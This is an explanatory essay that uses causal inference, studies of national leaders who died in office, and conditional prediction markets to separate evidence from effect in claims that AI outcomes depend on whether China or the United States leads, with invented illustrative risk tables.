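# Evidence and effect in arguments about who should lead AI

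## Finding that an actor leads and making it lead

"Things go worse if China leads" is a common kind of claim in debates about artificial intelligence. It can be a forecast that futures in which China turns out to have the most capable AI end badly more often than futures in which the United States does. It can also be a causal claim that putting China in the lead, without changing anything that came before, would make the outcome worse. The forecast can be right even if the causal claim is wrong, because a future in which China has caught up with the United States probably differs from the others in many ways besides who leads.

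The difference between finding that an actor leads and making it lead matters for policy and investment. Governments restrict chip exports and investors fund new companies partly because they believe AI will turn out better if some actors lead than if others do. The leading actor is the country, company or project with the most capable AI at the time that matters for the outcome. The outcomes that worry people include war and misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity. Nobody can rerun AI development with a different leader, so people imagine many scenarios and compare those in which their favoured actor leads with the rest.

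That comparison supports the forecast. Determining whether it also supports a policy requires causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates an action's effects from mere correlations. Much of its notation comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles.

### The two figures

The evidential figure is the probability of an outcome given that an actor turns out to lead, written P(outcome | actor leads). The interventional figure is the probability of the outcome if someone made the actor lead, written P(outcome | do(actor leads)). The "do" is Pearl's do-operator, which distinguishes making the actor lead from finding that it leads.

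Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain the operator with an ice cream example in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their statistics textbook. Ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because both increase in hot weather. An analyst who looks only at days with low ice cream sales will therefore find less crime. This is conditioning, which narrows attention to some of the cases and changes nothing in the world. A mayor who shuts the ice cream shops also lowers sales, but the weather and the crime stay the same. In a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects, the mayor's act deletes every arrow that points into ice cream sales. Sales no longer depend on the temperature, so they no longer indicate how hot it is.

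The philosopher Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, describes the same contrast in terms of information. Learning that someone has made something true means learning more than that it is true. This bears on the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory over which probability should guide a choice. A forecaster who hears only that China leads in 2030 will revise many beliefs about the preceding years, and may suspect that export controls failed or that American companies stumbled. The forecaster would have no such reason to revise them after hearing that some outside force put China in front.

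In the ice cream case, temperature is a confounder. In arguments about AI, a confounder is a fact about the world that influences both who leads and how things turn out. A mediator is something that a change of leader affects and that in turn affects the outcome. If Chinese developers would spend less on safety than American ones, and less spending means more accidents, then safety spending is a mediator, and the extra accidents are part of the effect of a Chinese lead. An analyst who wants the interventional figure has to remove the influence of confounders and keep the influence of mediators, and most of the difficulty is in telling the two apart.

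### A close race and a wide margin

Suppose a forecaster groups possible futures by how close the AI race is two years before the arrival of the first system that could cause a catastrophe. Either China and the United States are close or the United States is far ahead, and the forecaster thinks these are equally likely. The leader is whichever country has the most capable AI when that system arrives. Close races are dangerous whoever wins, because both sides cut corners. All the numbers here are invented.

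| State of the race | Share of futures | How often China ends up leading | Catastrophe risk if the US leads | Catastrophe risk if China leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 50% | 40% | 30% | 32% |
| Wide American margin | 50% | 5% | 10% | 12% |

In each row a Chinese lead adds 2 percentage points of risk. That is all the harm it does.

China leads in 225 of 1,000 such futures, and 200 of those (89%) are close races. Catastrophe occurs in 64 of the 200 close races and 3 of the other 25, or 29.8% of the Chinese-led futures. The United States leads in the remaining 775 futures, of which only 300 are close races. Catastrophe occurs in 17.7% of the US-led futures. The evidential figures therefore differ by 12 percentage points, six times the increase in risk that a Chinese lead causes in any row of the table.

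The interventional figures give the risk if someone chose which country leads in all 1,000 futures. Half of the futures would still be close races, so the risk with China in front is the plain average of 32% and 12%, which is 22%. With the United States in front, it is the average of 30% and 10%, which is 20%, so the gap is 2 points.

The rule behind this second calculation is the adjustment formula. Write X for the leader, Y for the outcome and z for a type of world:

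P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z), summed over every type z.

The interventional figure averages the risk under a given leader across the types of world, weighting each type by its overall frequency, P(z). The evidential figure averages the same risks but weights each type by P(z | X), its frequency among the futures where that actor leads. Close races get a weight of 89% in the Chinese evidential figure and 50% in the interventional one, and this difference accounts for the whole discrepancy.

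### When the formula is valid

Pearl and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that an intervention leaves two things unchanged. The first is the mix of world types, so making China lead must not change the proportion of close races to wide margins. The second is how the outcome responds. Within a given type of world, the risk under a Chinese lead must be the same whether China got there by itself or somebody put it there. They call a violation of this second condition a side effect, and their example is a patient who takes a drug against religious objections and may recover differently from one who takes it willingly. Similarly, a Chinese laboratory that leads because it stole an American model may understand that model less well than a laboratory that built its own.

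The textbook uses the backdoor criterion to decide which facts to adjust for. The set of facts must include no consequence of X, and it must block every path in the diagram that connects X to Y and begins with an arrow into X, because such paths carry association that does not come from X's influence.

The criterion does not require measuring every confounder. In one of the textbook's cases, patients' social and economic status affects both who gets a drug and how much they weigh, and weight affects recovery. The study never recorded status, but adjusting for weight is enough if status influences recovery only through weight. Similarly, the competence of the American government might influence both who leads and how dangerous things get, and nobody knows how to measure it. A forecaster can adjust for the American margin instead if competence affects the danger only by widening or narrowing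 that margin. This would not be enough if competent governments also write better safety rules.

Sometimes no measured fact can separate causation from association. Pearl and colleagues recall the tobacco industry's theory that some gene caused both a craving for nicotine and a tendency to lung cancer. If the causal diagram contains only smoking, cancer and an unobserved gene, no amount of data can show how much of the association between smoking and cancer is causal. An analyst can at best calculate how strongly the gene would have to influence both to explain the whole association.

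Arguments about who should lead AI have another problem: nobody has data on the future, so every entry in the table is a judgment. The formula is still a way to check whether a forecaster's conclusions follow from those judgments. Someone who accepts the table but cites a 12-point gap as the harm of a Chinese lead has made an arithmetic mistake, whatever the true risks are.

### Splitting the gap

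The 12 points divide exactly into a part that the leader causes and a part that the leader does not. The division needs one extra number: the risk that the 225 Chinese-led futures would have carried with the United States in front. That is 30% in 200 of them and 10% in 25, or 27.78% overall. To two decimals, then:

29.78 − 17.74 = (29.78 − 27.78) + (27.78 − 17.74) = 2.00 + 10.04.

The 2 points are the effect. The 10 points are the selection term, the part of the gap between two groups of scenarios that would remain if the leader made no difference. They come entirely from the fact that China tends to lead in worlds that were dangerous already. In general, for an actor A and a rival B,

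P(Y | A leads) − P(Y | B leads) = [P(Y | A leads) − P(Y if B had led | A leads)] + [P(Y if B had led | A leads) − P(Y | B leads)].

The opening bracket on the right is the effect of A's lead, and the closing one is the selection term.

Finding that an actor leads can be evidence of higher risk even when making it lead would lower the risk. Suppose the table were changed so that a Chinese lead made every world 2 points safer than an American one, with risks of 28% in close races and 8% elsewhere. The evidential figure for China would be 25.8%, still 8 points worse than the American 17.7%. A reader of scenarios would conclude that a Chinese lead is dangerous, but a policy of preventing one would raise the risk. This pattern is called Simpson's paradox. In an example from Pearl and colleagues, a drug raises the recovery rate from 87% to 93% among men and from 69% to 73% among women, yet patients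 who took it recovered less often overall, 78% against 83%, because most of them were women, who recovered less often with or without it. The adjustment formula corrects for this and gives 83.2% recovery if everyone takes the drug and 78.2% if no one does.

The bracket measures the effect of A's lead in the futures where A actually leads. This equals the gap between the interventional figures only when the effect is the same in every future, as it is in the original table. Suppose instead that a Chinese lead adds 6 points of risk in a close race and removes 2 points otherwise. Averaged over all futures, a Chinese lead would still add 2 points. It would add an average of 5.1 points in the futures where China leads, most of which are close races, and 1.1 points in the futures where the United States leads.

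Which of these numbers matters depends on the decision. A policy that would prevent a Chinese lead has its effect in futures where China would otherwise have led, so the relevant number is 5.1. The relevant number is 1.1 for a policy that risks giving China a lead, because it does harm in futures where China would not otherwise have led.

### When closeness is a consequence

The analysis so far assumes that the closeness of the race comes before the lead. If instead who leads determines how close the race is, and nothing in the background influences both the leader and the outcome, then no arrow points into the leader and an intervention has none to delete. The numbers in the table stay the same, but the interventional figures now equal the evidential ones, 29.8% and 17.7%, and the whole 12-point difference is an effect of who leads.

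Pearl and colleagues make this point with a drug that works partly by altering blood pressure. If the study records blood pressure after the drug has acted, an analyst who adjusts for it removes part of the drug's effect and gets the wrong answer. The forum post *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?* gives an odder case. A judge tells a jury to act as if the accused had never joined a certain street brawl, and the jurors know that the accused belongs to a gang whose members all took part. If belonging to the gang led people to brawl, the accused would still be a member without having joined the brawl. If the brawl was the gang's initiation ceremony, then without it the jurors have no reason to think the accused was ever a member. The jurors' observations fit both explanations equally well.

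A pure reversal is hard to believe for AI, since the state of the race two years earlier plainly affects who wins, but a mixture is plausible. China cannot go from far behind to in front without closing the gap, and closing it may frighten both sides into cutting corners. If someone tries to make China lead from the forecaster's starting position of half close races and half wide margins, the risk in the close half is 32%, as before. In the other half, the effort has to produce a close race before it can produce a Chinese lead, so the risk there is also 32%, and nobody could reach the future described by the table's 12% this way.

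If China is made to lead, the risk is 32%. If the United States is made to lead, the margins stay as they were and the risk is 20%. The difference is again 12 points, by coincidence, but this time all of it is an effect of who leads. The change of leader itself adds 2 points, and the closer race that results adds 10. A forecaster who adjusted for how close the race was by the end would report only the 2 points.

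So closeness is a confounder at one date and a mediator at another, and nobody can check an argument that leaves out the date or how the actor came to lead. A theft of American models closes the gap overnight, while a long American pause might leave China far ahead of everyone else.

### Two ways to suppose that China had led

The same ambiguity arises when people ask what would have happened if someone else had been in the lead. Günther (2022), in *Causal and Evidential Conditionals*, discusses an example about King Ludwig of Bavaria. Whenever the King is in his castle, the flag is up and the lights are on. A passer-by sees the lights on and the flag down, and remarks that if the flag had been up, the King would have been in the castle. This is reasonable as a statement about evidence but not about causes, since raising the flag would not bring the King to the castle. Günther calls such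 a conditional backtracking when it runs from an effect to the causes that must have produced it.

*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives the distinction a mathematical form. An interventional counterfactual supposes that a fact had been different by overriding the causal law that produced it, while keeping the background conditions the same. A backtracking counterfactual keeps all the causal laws and changes the background conditions, preferably as little as possible, to make the supposed fact true.

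Their worked example has three quantities. A is random, B equals A plus its own chance term, and C equals A plus B plus another chance term. Here, A can stand for the state of the race, B for China's standing in it, and C for the danger. Someone who observes A = 1, B = 2 and C = 2 can work out that the chance terms for B and C were 1 and −1. What would C have been if B had been 3?

On the interventional reading, we set B to 3 and leave A at 1, so C is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. On the backtracking reading, something upstream of B must have been different to make B 3. If A was 2 instead of 1, C is 4. If A and the chance term in B each rose to 1.5, C is 3.5. If only B's chance term changed, C is 3, the same as under the intervention. Backtracking therefore gives no single value for C until someone specifies which parts of the past were different.

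In the same model, someone who has observed nothing yet and then finds that B is 3 would expect C to be 4.5, because a high B suggests a high A. If they instead set B to 3, they would expect C to be 3.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues regard backtracking and the other mode as suited to different tasks, and they cite psychological experiments in which people switch between the two according to context. Backtracking suits diagnostic questions, such as what must have gone wrong in American policy if China leads in 2030. The mistake is to answer that question, build those failures into the scenario, and then count the resulting disasters against Chinese leadership.

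Historians and political scientists have rules against doing this by accident. The best known is the minimal-rewrite rule, which the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed in 1996. Under this rule, a counterfactual should change as little of the actual past as possible. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, applies it to the question of whether the United States would have invaded Iraq under Al Gore. A few disputed ballots in Florida would have made Gore president, and almost everything else about the country in 2000 could have stayed the same. Whether Gore would then have kept out of Iraq is a separate and harder question, and at least one book-length study concludes that he would probably have gone to war. Levy's example of a bad rewrite is the claim that a democratic Soviet Union would have meant no Cold War. Anything that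 could have made the Soviet Union democratic by 1945 would have changed so much else that nobody could attribute the absence of a Cold War to democracy.

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, states the underlying requirement more exactly, using a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A supposition must be cotenable with the background facts that the argument holds fixed, meaning that those facts could still have obtained if the supposed event had occurred. Fearon separates this requirement from the question of whether the event could have happened, which historians often raise but which is irrelevant here. A critic has to show that the change would have brought other changes that also affected the outcome. For instance, one theory of the First World War blames the general belief in 1914 that attackers held the advantage. Fearon reports a critic's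 reply that if statesmen had believed in the strength of defence, they would have faced a different strategic problem, which might also have ended in war.

Cotenability applies to changes both before and after the event, but the two count differently in a causal claim. If Americans become alarmed after China pulls ahead, their alarm is part of the effect of China's lead. Ten years of American neglect beforehand is part of the background. Someone who adds that neglect to the scenario has changed two things but attributes the result to the lead alone, which is a mistake unless neglect is the policy under discussion.

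Fearon expects small causes, such as a particular policy decision, to pass the test more easily than big ones such as nationalism. Levy adds that a rewrite of history is better when the supposed event was more likely beforehand. By both standards, supposing that China leads means something different in each row of the table. In a close race, where China had a 40% chance anyway, a Chinese lead may require only that one training run finish a month sooner. Against a wide American margin, where the chance was 5%, it may require a different chip industry, which is closer to supposing a democratic Soviet Union. Levy finds it easiest to defend swaps of individual people, through assassinations, deaths in office and close elections, because each can replace one leader with another without changing the political system or the economy.

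## National leaders who died in office

Deaths in office are common enough that economists have used them to measure how much it matters who rules a country. They usually measure the effect on economic growth, which governments have recorded for decades. Few other fields have quantified the effect of who leads.

Comparing growth under different rulers is a misleading way to measure their effect, because the economy also affects who rules and for how long. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, cite evidence that American voters are much more likely to re-elect an incumbent in a boom than in a recession, and that fast growth makes coups rarer. Suppose an economy that normally grows by 3% a year shrinks by 5%, colonels seize power, and growth then returns to 3%. Comparing growth under the two governments would attribute the 8-percentage-point rise to the colonels, even if the recovery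 would have come without them.

### Deaths as an intervention

Jones and Olken therefore looked for changes of leader that the economy had not caused. A leader's heart attack is about as likely in a good economic year as in a bad one, so studying such deaths comes close to deleting the arrows that run into the leader in a causal diagram. They excluded assassinations, because a crisis can provoke an assassin.

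The data cover 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Illness or accident killed 77 of them in office, and economic growth could be measured before and after 57 of these deaths. Heart disease was the most common cause, but Harold Holt of Australia drowned while skin-diving, and Don Stephen Senanayake of Sri Lanka died after a horse threw him. The leaders who died were on average eight years older than the typical leader in power but otherwise similar.

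For each death, the economists compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. Growth fluctuates anyway, so they asked whether it changed more around deaths than it normally does. Their main statistic is

J = the average, over all deaths, of (growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ²/T).

Here σ is the usual year-to-year variation in the country's growth, and T is the length of each window, five years. The divisor is the average squared change that random fluctuation alone would produce, so J should be about 1 if leaders make no difference.

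J was 1.31. If leaders made no difference, a value that high would occur about 6% of the time. A second test, which ranked each change against the changes in the same country in other years, gave an equivalent figure of 1.7%. When Jones and Olken moved both windows five or six years earlier, to periods that should show no effect of the death, J fell below 1. Growth in the previous year did not predict when leaders died.

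The excess over 1 gives the size of the effect. If a new leader's quality is unrelated to the old one's, a difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changes annual growth by

√((J − 1) × σ² ÷ T) = √(0.312 × 0.06² ÷ 5) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 percentage points. A leader one standard deviation above average is better than roughly five in six. If successors tend to resemble their predecessors, the true effect is larger, because each death then replaces a leader with a similar one.

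J squares the changes, so it doesn't measure their direction. Growth in China averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards, but across all 57 deaths the average change was almost zero. The result therefore shows that leaders differ in their effect on growth, but not which kind of leader is better.

The effect came from autocracies. J was 1.62 for the 29 autocrats, which implies an effect of 2.1 points, and 1.00 for the 22 democratic leaders. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest in regimes without political parties, though that group includes only nine deaths. Inflation also changed after autocrats died. Jones and Olken found no change in armed conflict, but they warn that wars may be too rare for a change to show up in such a small sample.

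The result for democracies, a J near 1, could mean that leaders have little power over growth or that elections keep producing leaders of much the same quality. In the second case, an unusual leader might still make a large difference.

### Assassins who missed

The same two economists later studied assassinations too. Attempts on leaders' lives are more common in troubled countries, but whether an attempt succeeds is largely luck. In November 1939, for example, a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Hitler had left. *Hit or Miss?* (2009) compares countries where an assassin killed the leader with countries where the leader survived an attempt. Both groups had whatever conditions provoke an attempt, so those conditions cannot easily explain a difference between them.

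Of 298 assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 succeeded. A transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was killed than after a failed attempt on one. Killing a democratic leader had no comparable effect on institutions. Because the 13-point difference is between successful and failed attempts, it includes the effects of anything surviving autocrats did in response, such as cracking down on opponents.

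### Shuffling the terms of office

Both designs discard most changes of leader. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, devised a test that keeps nearly all of them. They first calculate how much of the variation in an outcome is explained by who was in office each year. Then they shuffle the order of each country's leaders, keeping the length of every term the same, and repeat the calculation. If leaders matter, the real terms should fit the data better than almost all of the shuffled ones.

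Their figures for American mayors show why the shuffling is necessary. The real terms of office account for 60.8% of the variation in local employment, and the shuffled terms account for 60.6% on average. This is because employment rises and falls in long waves, so almost any division of the years into terms will account for some of the variation. Without the shuffled terms for comparison, the 60.8% would suggest that mayors have a large effect on their local economies.

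| Leaders and outcome | Variation the real terms account for | Average for shuffled terms | Shuffles that fit better than the real terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All national leaders, growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| Countries that were always autocracies | 17.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% |
| Countries that were always democracies | 38.9% | 39.1% | 50.6% |
| Countries that changed between the two | 27.8% | 24.0% | 0.6% |
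| US governors, property crime | 18.2% | 16.6% | 3.8% |
| US mayors, employment | 60.8% | 60.6% | 42.9% |
| Chief executives, return on assets | 13.6% | 14.7% | 41.1% |
| American football coaches (NFL), wins | 35.0% | 31.8% | 1.5% |

For national leaders, Berry and Fowler estimate that a one standard deviation increase in quality raises annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, almost the same as the estimate from deaths. State governors affected revenue, federal aid and property crime, but not income or employment. Coaches clearly affected winning in all six professional and college competitions. Chief executives of large American companies had a statistically significant effect, at the usual 5% level, on only one of nine measures, their firms' cash holdings. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance more than a third of the time. As with democracies, this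 may mean that chief executives have little influence or that companies hire people who perform about equally well.

### Which results survive

Berry and Fowler object that a sudden death may disrupt a country whoever takes over. They cite a study in which annual growth was 0.2 points lower in the five years after such deaths. Such disruption would be what the previous section called a side effect of the way the leader changed. Jones and Olken had anticipated the problem and tried delaying the start of the post-death window by one or two years. J hardly changed, at 1.27 and 1.31, but the ranking test weakened, with chance figures of 7.5% and 17%. Growth also rose slightly after the deaths of autocrats, which is hard to reconcile with disruption as the main explanation.

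The shuffling test has a different weakness, because most of its leadership changes are not accidents. On average, a national leader in its data has a 19% chance of being gone the next year, and a year of growth one standard deviation above normal lowers that chance by 2.4 percentage points. Berry and Fowler simulated leaders who had no effect on growth but lost office at this rate, and their test wrongly found an effect 5.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The simulation does not cover events that remove a ruler and damage the economy at once, such as an invasion or a revolution. The deaths in Jones and Olken's sample largely avoid that problem, and simulations of the shuffling test show that disruption would make the test less likely to find an effect. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement on 1.5 points is better evidence than either result alone.

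It also helps that they used different growth figures. Jones and Olken took theirs from version 6.1 of the Penn World Table, a standard international dataset, while Berry and Fowler used the Maddison Project, with figures back to 1876. *Is Newer Better?* (Johnson, Larson and colleagues, 2009) found that the Penn World Table's growth rates, especially the annual ones, change a good deal between releases. Equatorial Guinea was the slowest-growing of 40 African countries over the last quarter of the twentieth century in version 6.1 and the second fastest in version 6.2.

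So the finding that national leaders affect growth looks solid outside established democracies. Neither study detects an effect within them, and neither can tell whether democratic leaders lack influence or merely resemble one another. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, also estimate that leader quality varies more among autocrats. (Berry and Fowler cite the same paper for the opposite conclusion, but its text reports more variation in autocracies.)

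A country's growth under a leader is a poor measure of how much the leader contributed to it. Easterly and Pennings tried to estimate each leader's contribution, and could distinguish it from zero for only about 45 of 650 leaders. Average growth during a leader's time in office was a worse guide to that contribution than assuming that all leaders were equally good. Easterly and Pennings's best method credits a leader with about a sixth of the difference between actual and expected growth, so a leader whose country grew 3 points faster than expected gets credit for roughly half a point. In the published version, Easterly and Pennings (2025) use a more robust measure of uncertainty and still find it hard to identify which leaders were good or bad for growth.

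Evidence that leaders matter in general does not show which of two candidates is better. Anyone arguing that a particular country or company should be ahead in AI needs evidence that it would be a better leader than its rivals.

### What is missing for AI

These designs need many leaders, some chance in when they change, and a measured outcome. Among more than a thousand national leaders, only 57 deaths in office were usable. AI has had a handful of leading companies and, so far, only one leading country, the United States. Companies often overtake one another in model rankings, but these short leads do not come at the time that matters for a catastrophe.

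Chip supply, investment and government policy largely decide which country leads in AI, and chance matters little. Each of those three factors may also affect how dangerous AI becomes. Between two companies that are nearly level, a failed training run or the departure of one researcher might decide which one leads. Such accidents are the closest equivalent in AI to a national leader dying of a heart attack. Someone who studied them would learn what happens when close rivals trade places, but little about what would happen if a distant follower took the lead.

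The outcome is the hardest part to replace. Economic growth is measured every year in every country, whereas a misaligned takeover could happen only once, and there might be nobody left to study it. Even if history could be repeated, small effects would be hard to detect. In the previous section's invented example, having China lead instead of the United States raised the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 22%. A researcher would need about 6,500 randomly assigned histories under each leader to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

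The size of the effect also would not carry over from rulers to AI developers. When a president dies, the successor inherits the same ministries, army and economy, and often the same party. Replacing one leading American company with another leaves the country's laws and government in place, but it changes the chief executive, the staff, the models and the safety practices. Berry and Fowler's weak results for chief executives concern successive heads of the same firm, so they do not show that which firm leads matters little.

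Jones and Olken interpret the contrast between autocracies and democracies as a sign that institutions limit what one person can do. If China overtook the United States, the leading developers would have different institutions around them, including different courts, regulators and armed forces. Studies of one ruler succeeding another within the same state cannot measure the effect of that change, which could be much larger or smaller than 1.5 points of growth would suggest.

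## Prediction markets that depend on who wins

No historical sample can show how AI turns out under different leaders, but people can bet on the outcomes. A conditional prediction market cancels all bets unless a stated condition comes true. One market might take bets on whether a major war breaks out by 2040 if a Chinese company builds the first general AI, and another on whether one breaks out by then if an American company does. The difference between the two prices seems to measure how much the leader matters.

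The economist Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), traces the idea to an article he published in 1999. He proposed that organisations run such a market for each of their options and consult the prices before choosing, and he later called governing this way futarchy. Critics reply that the prices show what to expect if an option is chosen, but not what choosing it would cause. They are right about ordinary conditional markets, but whether a better design can fix the problem is still disputed.

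### What a conditional price measures

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), uses the example of a treaty to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A pessimist stakes $9 that emissions will rise over the next ten years, and an optimist stakes $1 that they will fall. If the treaty becomes law, the pessimist wins $1 if emissions rise and loses $9 if they fall. If the treaty never becomes law, both get their money back.

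Write p for the probability that emissions rise given that the treaty becomes law. The pessimist's expected profit is

P(treaty) × [p × $1 − (1 − p) × $9],

which is zero when p is 0.9. The chance of the treaty passing multiplies the whole expression, so it affects how often money changes hands but not which odds are fair. Traders who think p is above 0.9 side with the pessimist and those who think it is lower side with the optimist, until the odds match their combined estimate of p.

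That p is an evidential figure. Traders make money by knowing how often emissions rise in futures with a treaty, and the reason for the rise doesn't affect the payout. The treaty might do nothing, for example, but rising emissions might bring frightening weather that leads voters to demand one. Emissions would then rise more often in futures with the treaty than in futures without it. Asking about a treaty signed this year and emissions ten years later rules out this kind of reverse causation, but not confounding.

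Dynomight found a real example in a 2022 play-money market. Its prices implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4% if it did not. Most of that gap was probably causal, since a no-fly zone would set NATO and Russian aircraft against each other. But declaring one would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and therefore more likely to take other dangerous steps.

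Similarly, traders who accepted every number in the invented table of close races and wide margins would pay 29.8 cents for a contract worth $1 if catastrophe follows a Chinese lead, and 17.7 cents for the same contract on an American lead. Which country leads accounts for only 2 cents of the 12.1-cent difference.

### An election that makes no difference

In *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, Anders_H (2015) constructed a case in which every trader knows that the choice of president has no effect. Hillary Clinton is running against Jeb Bush. Kim Jong-un may launch a nuclear attack on the United States, unless a rebellion overthrows him first. The world is in one of seven equally likely states.

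| State | Does Kim fall? | Who wins if nobody intervenes | Attack if Clinton wins | Attack if Bush wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Clinton | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Clinton | No | No |
| 3 | No | Bush | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | No | Bush | No | No |
| 5 | Yes | Clinton | No | No |
| 6 | Yes | Bush | No | No |
| 7 | Yes | Bush | No | No |

If someone made Clinton win, an attack would follow in two of the seven states. The same is true for Bush, so the interventional probability of an attack is 2/7, or 28.6%, for both.

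The market sells contracts that pay $100 if a particular combination of events occurs. Only state 1 combines a Clinton victory with an attack, so that contract is worth $14.29. A Clinton victory without an attack covers states 2 and 5, so that one is worth $28.57. Dividing $14.29 by the sum of the two gives a 1/3 chance of an attack if Clinton wins. For Bush, who wins in four states and suffers an attack in one of them, the chance is 1/4. (These contracts involve no refunds, but a market with refunds would arrive at the same figures.)

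A voter who read the prices as effects would choose Bush to avoid a war, but that choice would not reduce the risk. The whole gap of 8.3 percentage points is a selection term. Kim survives in two of the three states where Clinton wins but in only half of those where Bush wins, so a Clinton victory is evidence that Kim is still in power. The risk of attack is 1/2 if Kim survives and zero if he falls, whoever is president. The adjustment formula weights those risks by 4/7 and 3/7, the probabilities that he survives or falls, and gives a risk of 2/7 for both candidates.

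One commenter objected that the gap disappears if traders know Kim's fate when they bet, because the prices would then be 1/2 for both candidates or zero for both. Anders_H replied that the problem arises when traders bet before the news and voters choose after it. That order of events matters in every later version of the argument.

Traders could also bet on each combination of candidate and confounder, and someone could then apply the formula to the prices. But each additional yes-or-no confounder doubles the number of markets, so ten confounders would require 2,048 markets for two candidates, and nearly all of those markets would end in refunds. People would also have to agree on which confounders to include.

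In January 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander suggested an easier method in *Mantic Monday*. In his example, GDP always rises 3 points more under a Democratic president than under a Republican. There is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before the election, which would add 5 points under either party and raise the Republican's chance of winning from 50% to 90%. Ordinary conditional prices would show a Democratic advantage of only 1.44 points. Alexander would have people bet today on what each conditional price will be the day before the election. By then everyone will know whether anyone has struck oil. If someone has, the prices will be 10 for the Democrat and 7 for the Republican. Otherwise they will be 5 and 2. Today's best estimates of those future prices are 6.25 and 3.25, which differ by the true 3 points.

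This is the adjustment formula again, because the figures for both parties give the oil a weight of 25%. Nobody has to list the confounders in advance. Alexander acknowledges that the method fails for anything that influences voters but is not yet reflected in the prices on the last day.

### When the price makes the decision

Anders_H thought the only sure fix was a binding promise to choose whichever candidate the market favoured. Kim's survival could then affect the election only through the price. In 2025, Dynomight used an example with two coins to argue that even this would fail.

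Suppose a market sells a contract on each of two coins. It flips the coin whose contract is more expensive, pays $1 if that coin lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads, so A is the slightly better coin to flip. But suppose traders will learn which way B lands before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price rises to $1 and the contract pays. If it always lands tails, its price collapses and its buyers get refunds. Nobody can lose by buying B for less than $1, so it trades far above A.

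Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, and Hanson quotes Dynomight's account of the result: traders bid B far above A, as predicted. The prices were right by the time the market closed, because everyone then knew which kind of coin B was. In a harsher version, each day brings a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about B comes out. Either event is equally likely to happen first, so a fair price x for B satisfies

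x = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41x),

which gives about 74 cents. The contract on A is worth 60 cents. If the market closes before the truth comes out, it flips the worse coin.

Dynomight also proved that no change to the payouts can solve this. The proof covers any payout that depends on the price paid, the final price and the outcome, with refunds whenever the final price is below some threshold. Suppose two traders both expect the market to approve a policy half the time, and the policy to succeed in 80% of those cases. They disagree only about the cases in which the market rejects it. One thinks the policy would have succeeded in 20% of them and the other 40%, so their overall estimates of its chance of success are 50% and 60%. Both get refunds in every case they disagree about, so any such payout offers them the same expected return. They will therefore pay the same price, which cannot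 equal both of their estimates.

Hanson accepts that the prices in both coin markets are badly biased, and calls the problem decision selection bias. He says it arises only when new information appears after traders set prices and the decision depends on that information. An organisation can avoid this by announcing the decision shortly before making it and by letting insiders trade. For the coin market that might close on any day, he would hold a new market before each possible closing, with waiting as a third option.

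The theorem and the reply are compatible. The theorem assumes that traders see some chance of a refund. Just before an announced decision, with no more news expected, that chance is close to zero for the option about to win, so its price can be accurate. The losing option's price may still be wrong, because bets on it will almost certainly be refunded and traders earn little by correcting it. But someone who thinks the losing option is better can buy it until it wins and then collect. So a well-timed market may identify the best option even though the gap between its prices is a poor measure of how much better that option is.

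Dynomight is right about prices that people read weeks before a decision, and about decisions that depend on anything traders do not know. For example, a new owner who fires a company's chief executive out of spite may then wreck the company, so prices can make a bad chief executive look valuable. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson discusses such cases, using a board that knows exactly what the company would be worth with and without its chief executive while traders know only the range. He shows that the prices can then favour keeping a chief executive even when, by the traders' own best estimates, the company would be worth more without them. He constructed that case to be as bad as possible, and when he varies the correlation between the two values, he finds that the advice from prices is usually right. This is reassuring only if real boards' knowledge resembles what his diagrams assume.

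### Confounders that traders create

According to an argument from January 2026, futarchy can produce its own confounder, even if nobody outside the market influences the decision. The main example is a proposal to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The statue would do slight harm, but traders might believe that a market approves such extravagance mostly when the economy is strong.

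Suppose welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, the two are equally likely, and the statue lowers welfare by 5. Traders expect approval in 60% of good times and 40% of bad times. Expected welfare is then 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 − 5 = 75 given approval and 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 given rejection, so the market approves the statue even though it lowers welfare. A stimulus package has the opposite problem, because approving one suggests that a recession is coming.

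The mathematical model behind this argument assumes that approval correlates with good times, rather than deriving the correlation from how traders bid. If all traders had the same information, a rich one could buy rejection contracts at prices from 70 to 75 until the market rejected the statue. This trader would know that the rejection did not signal hard times and that the contracts were therefore worth 75. The purchase is riskier if other traders have private bad news, because their trades may cause the rejection. So the bias depends on information that traders hold but the price does not yet reflect. The argument's author agrees that the bias would be worst when information is poor and scattered, which is also when pooling it in a market would be most useful.

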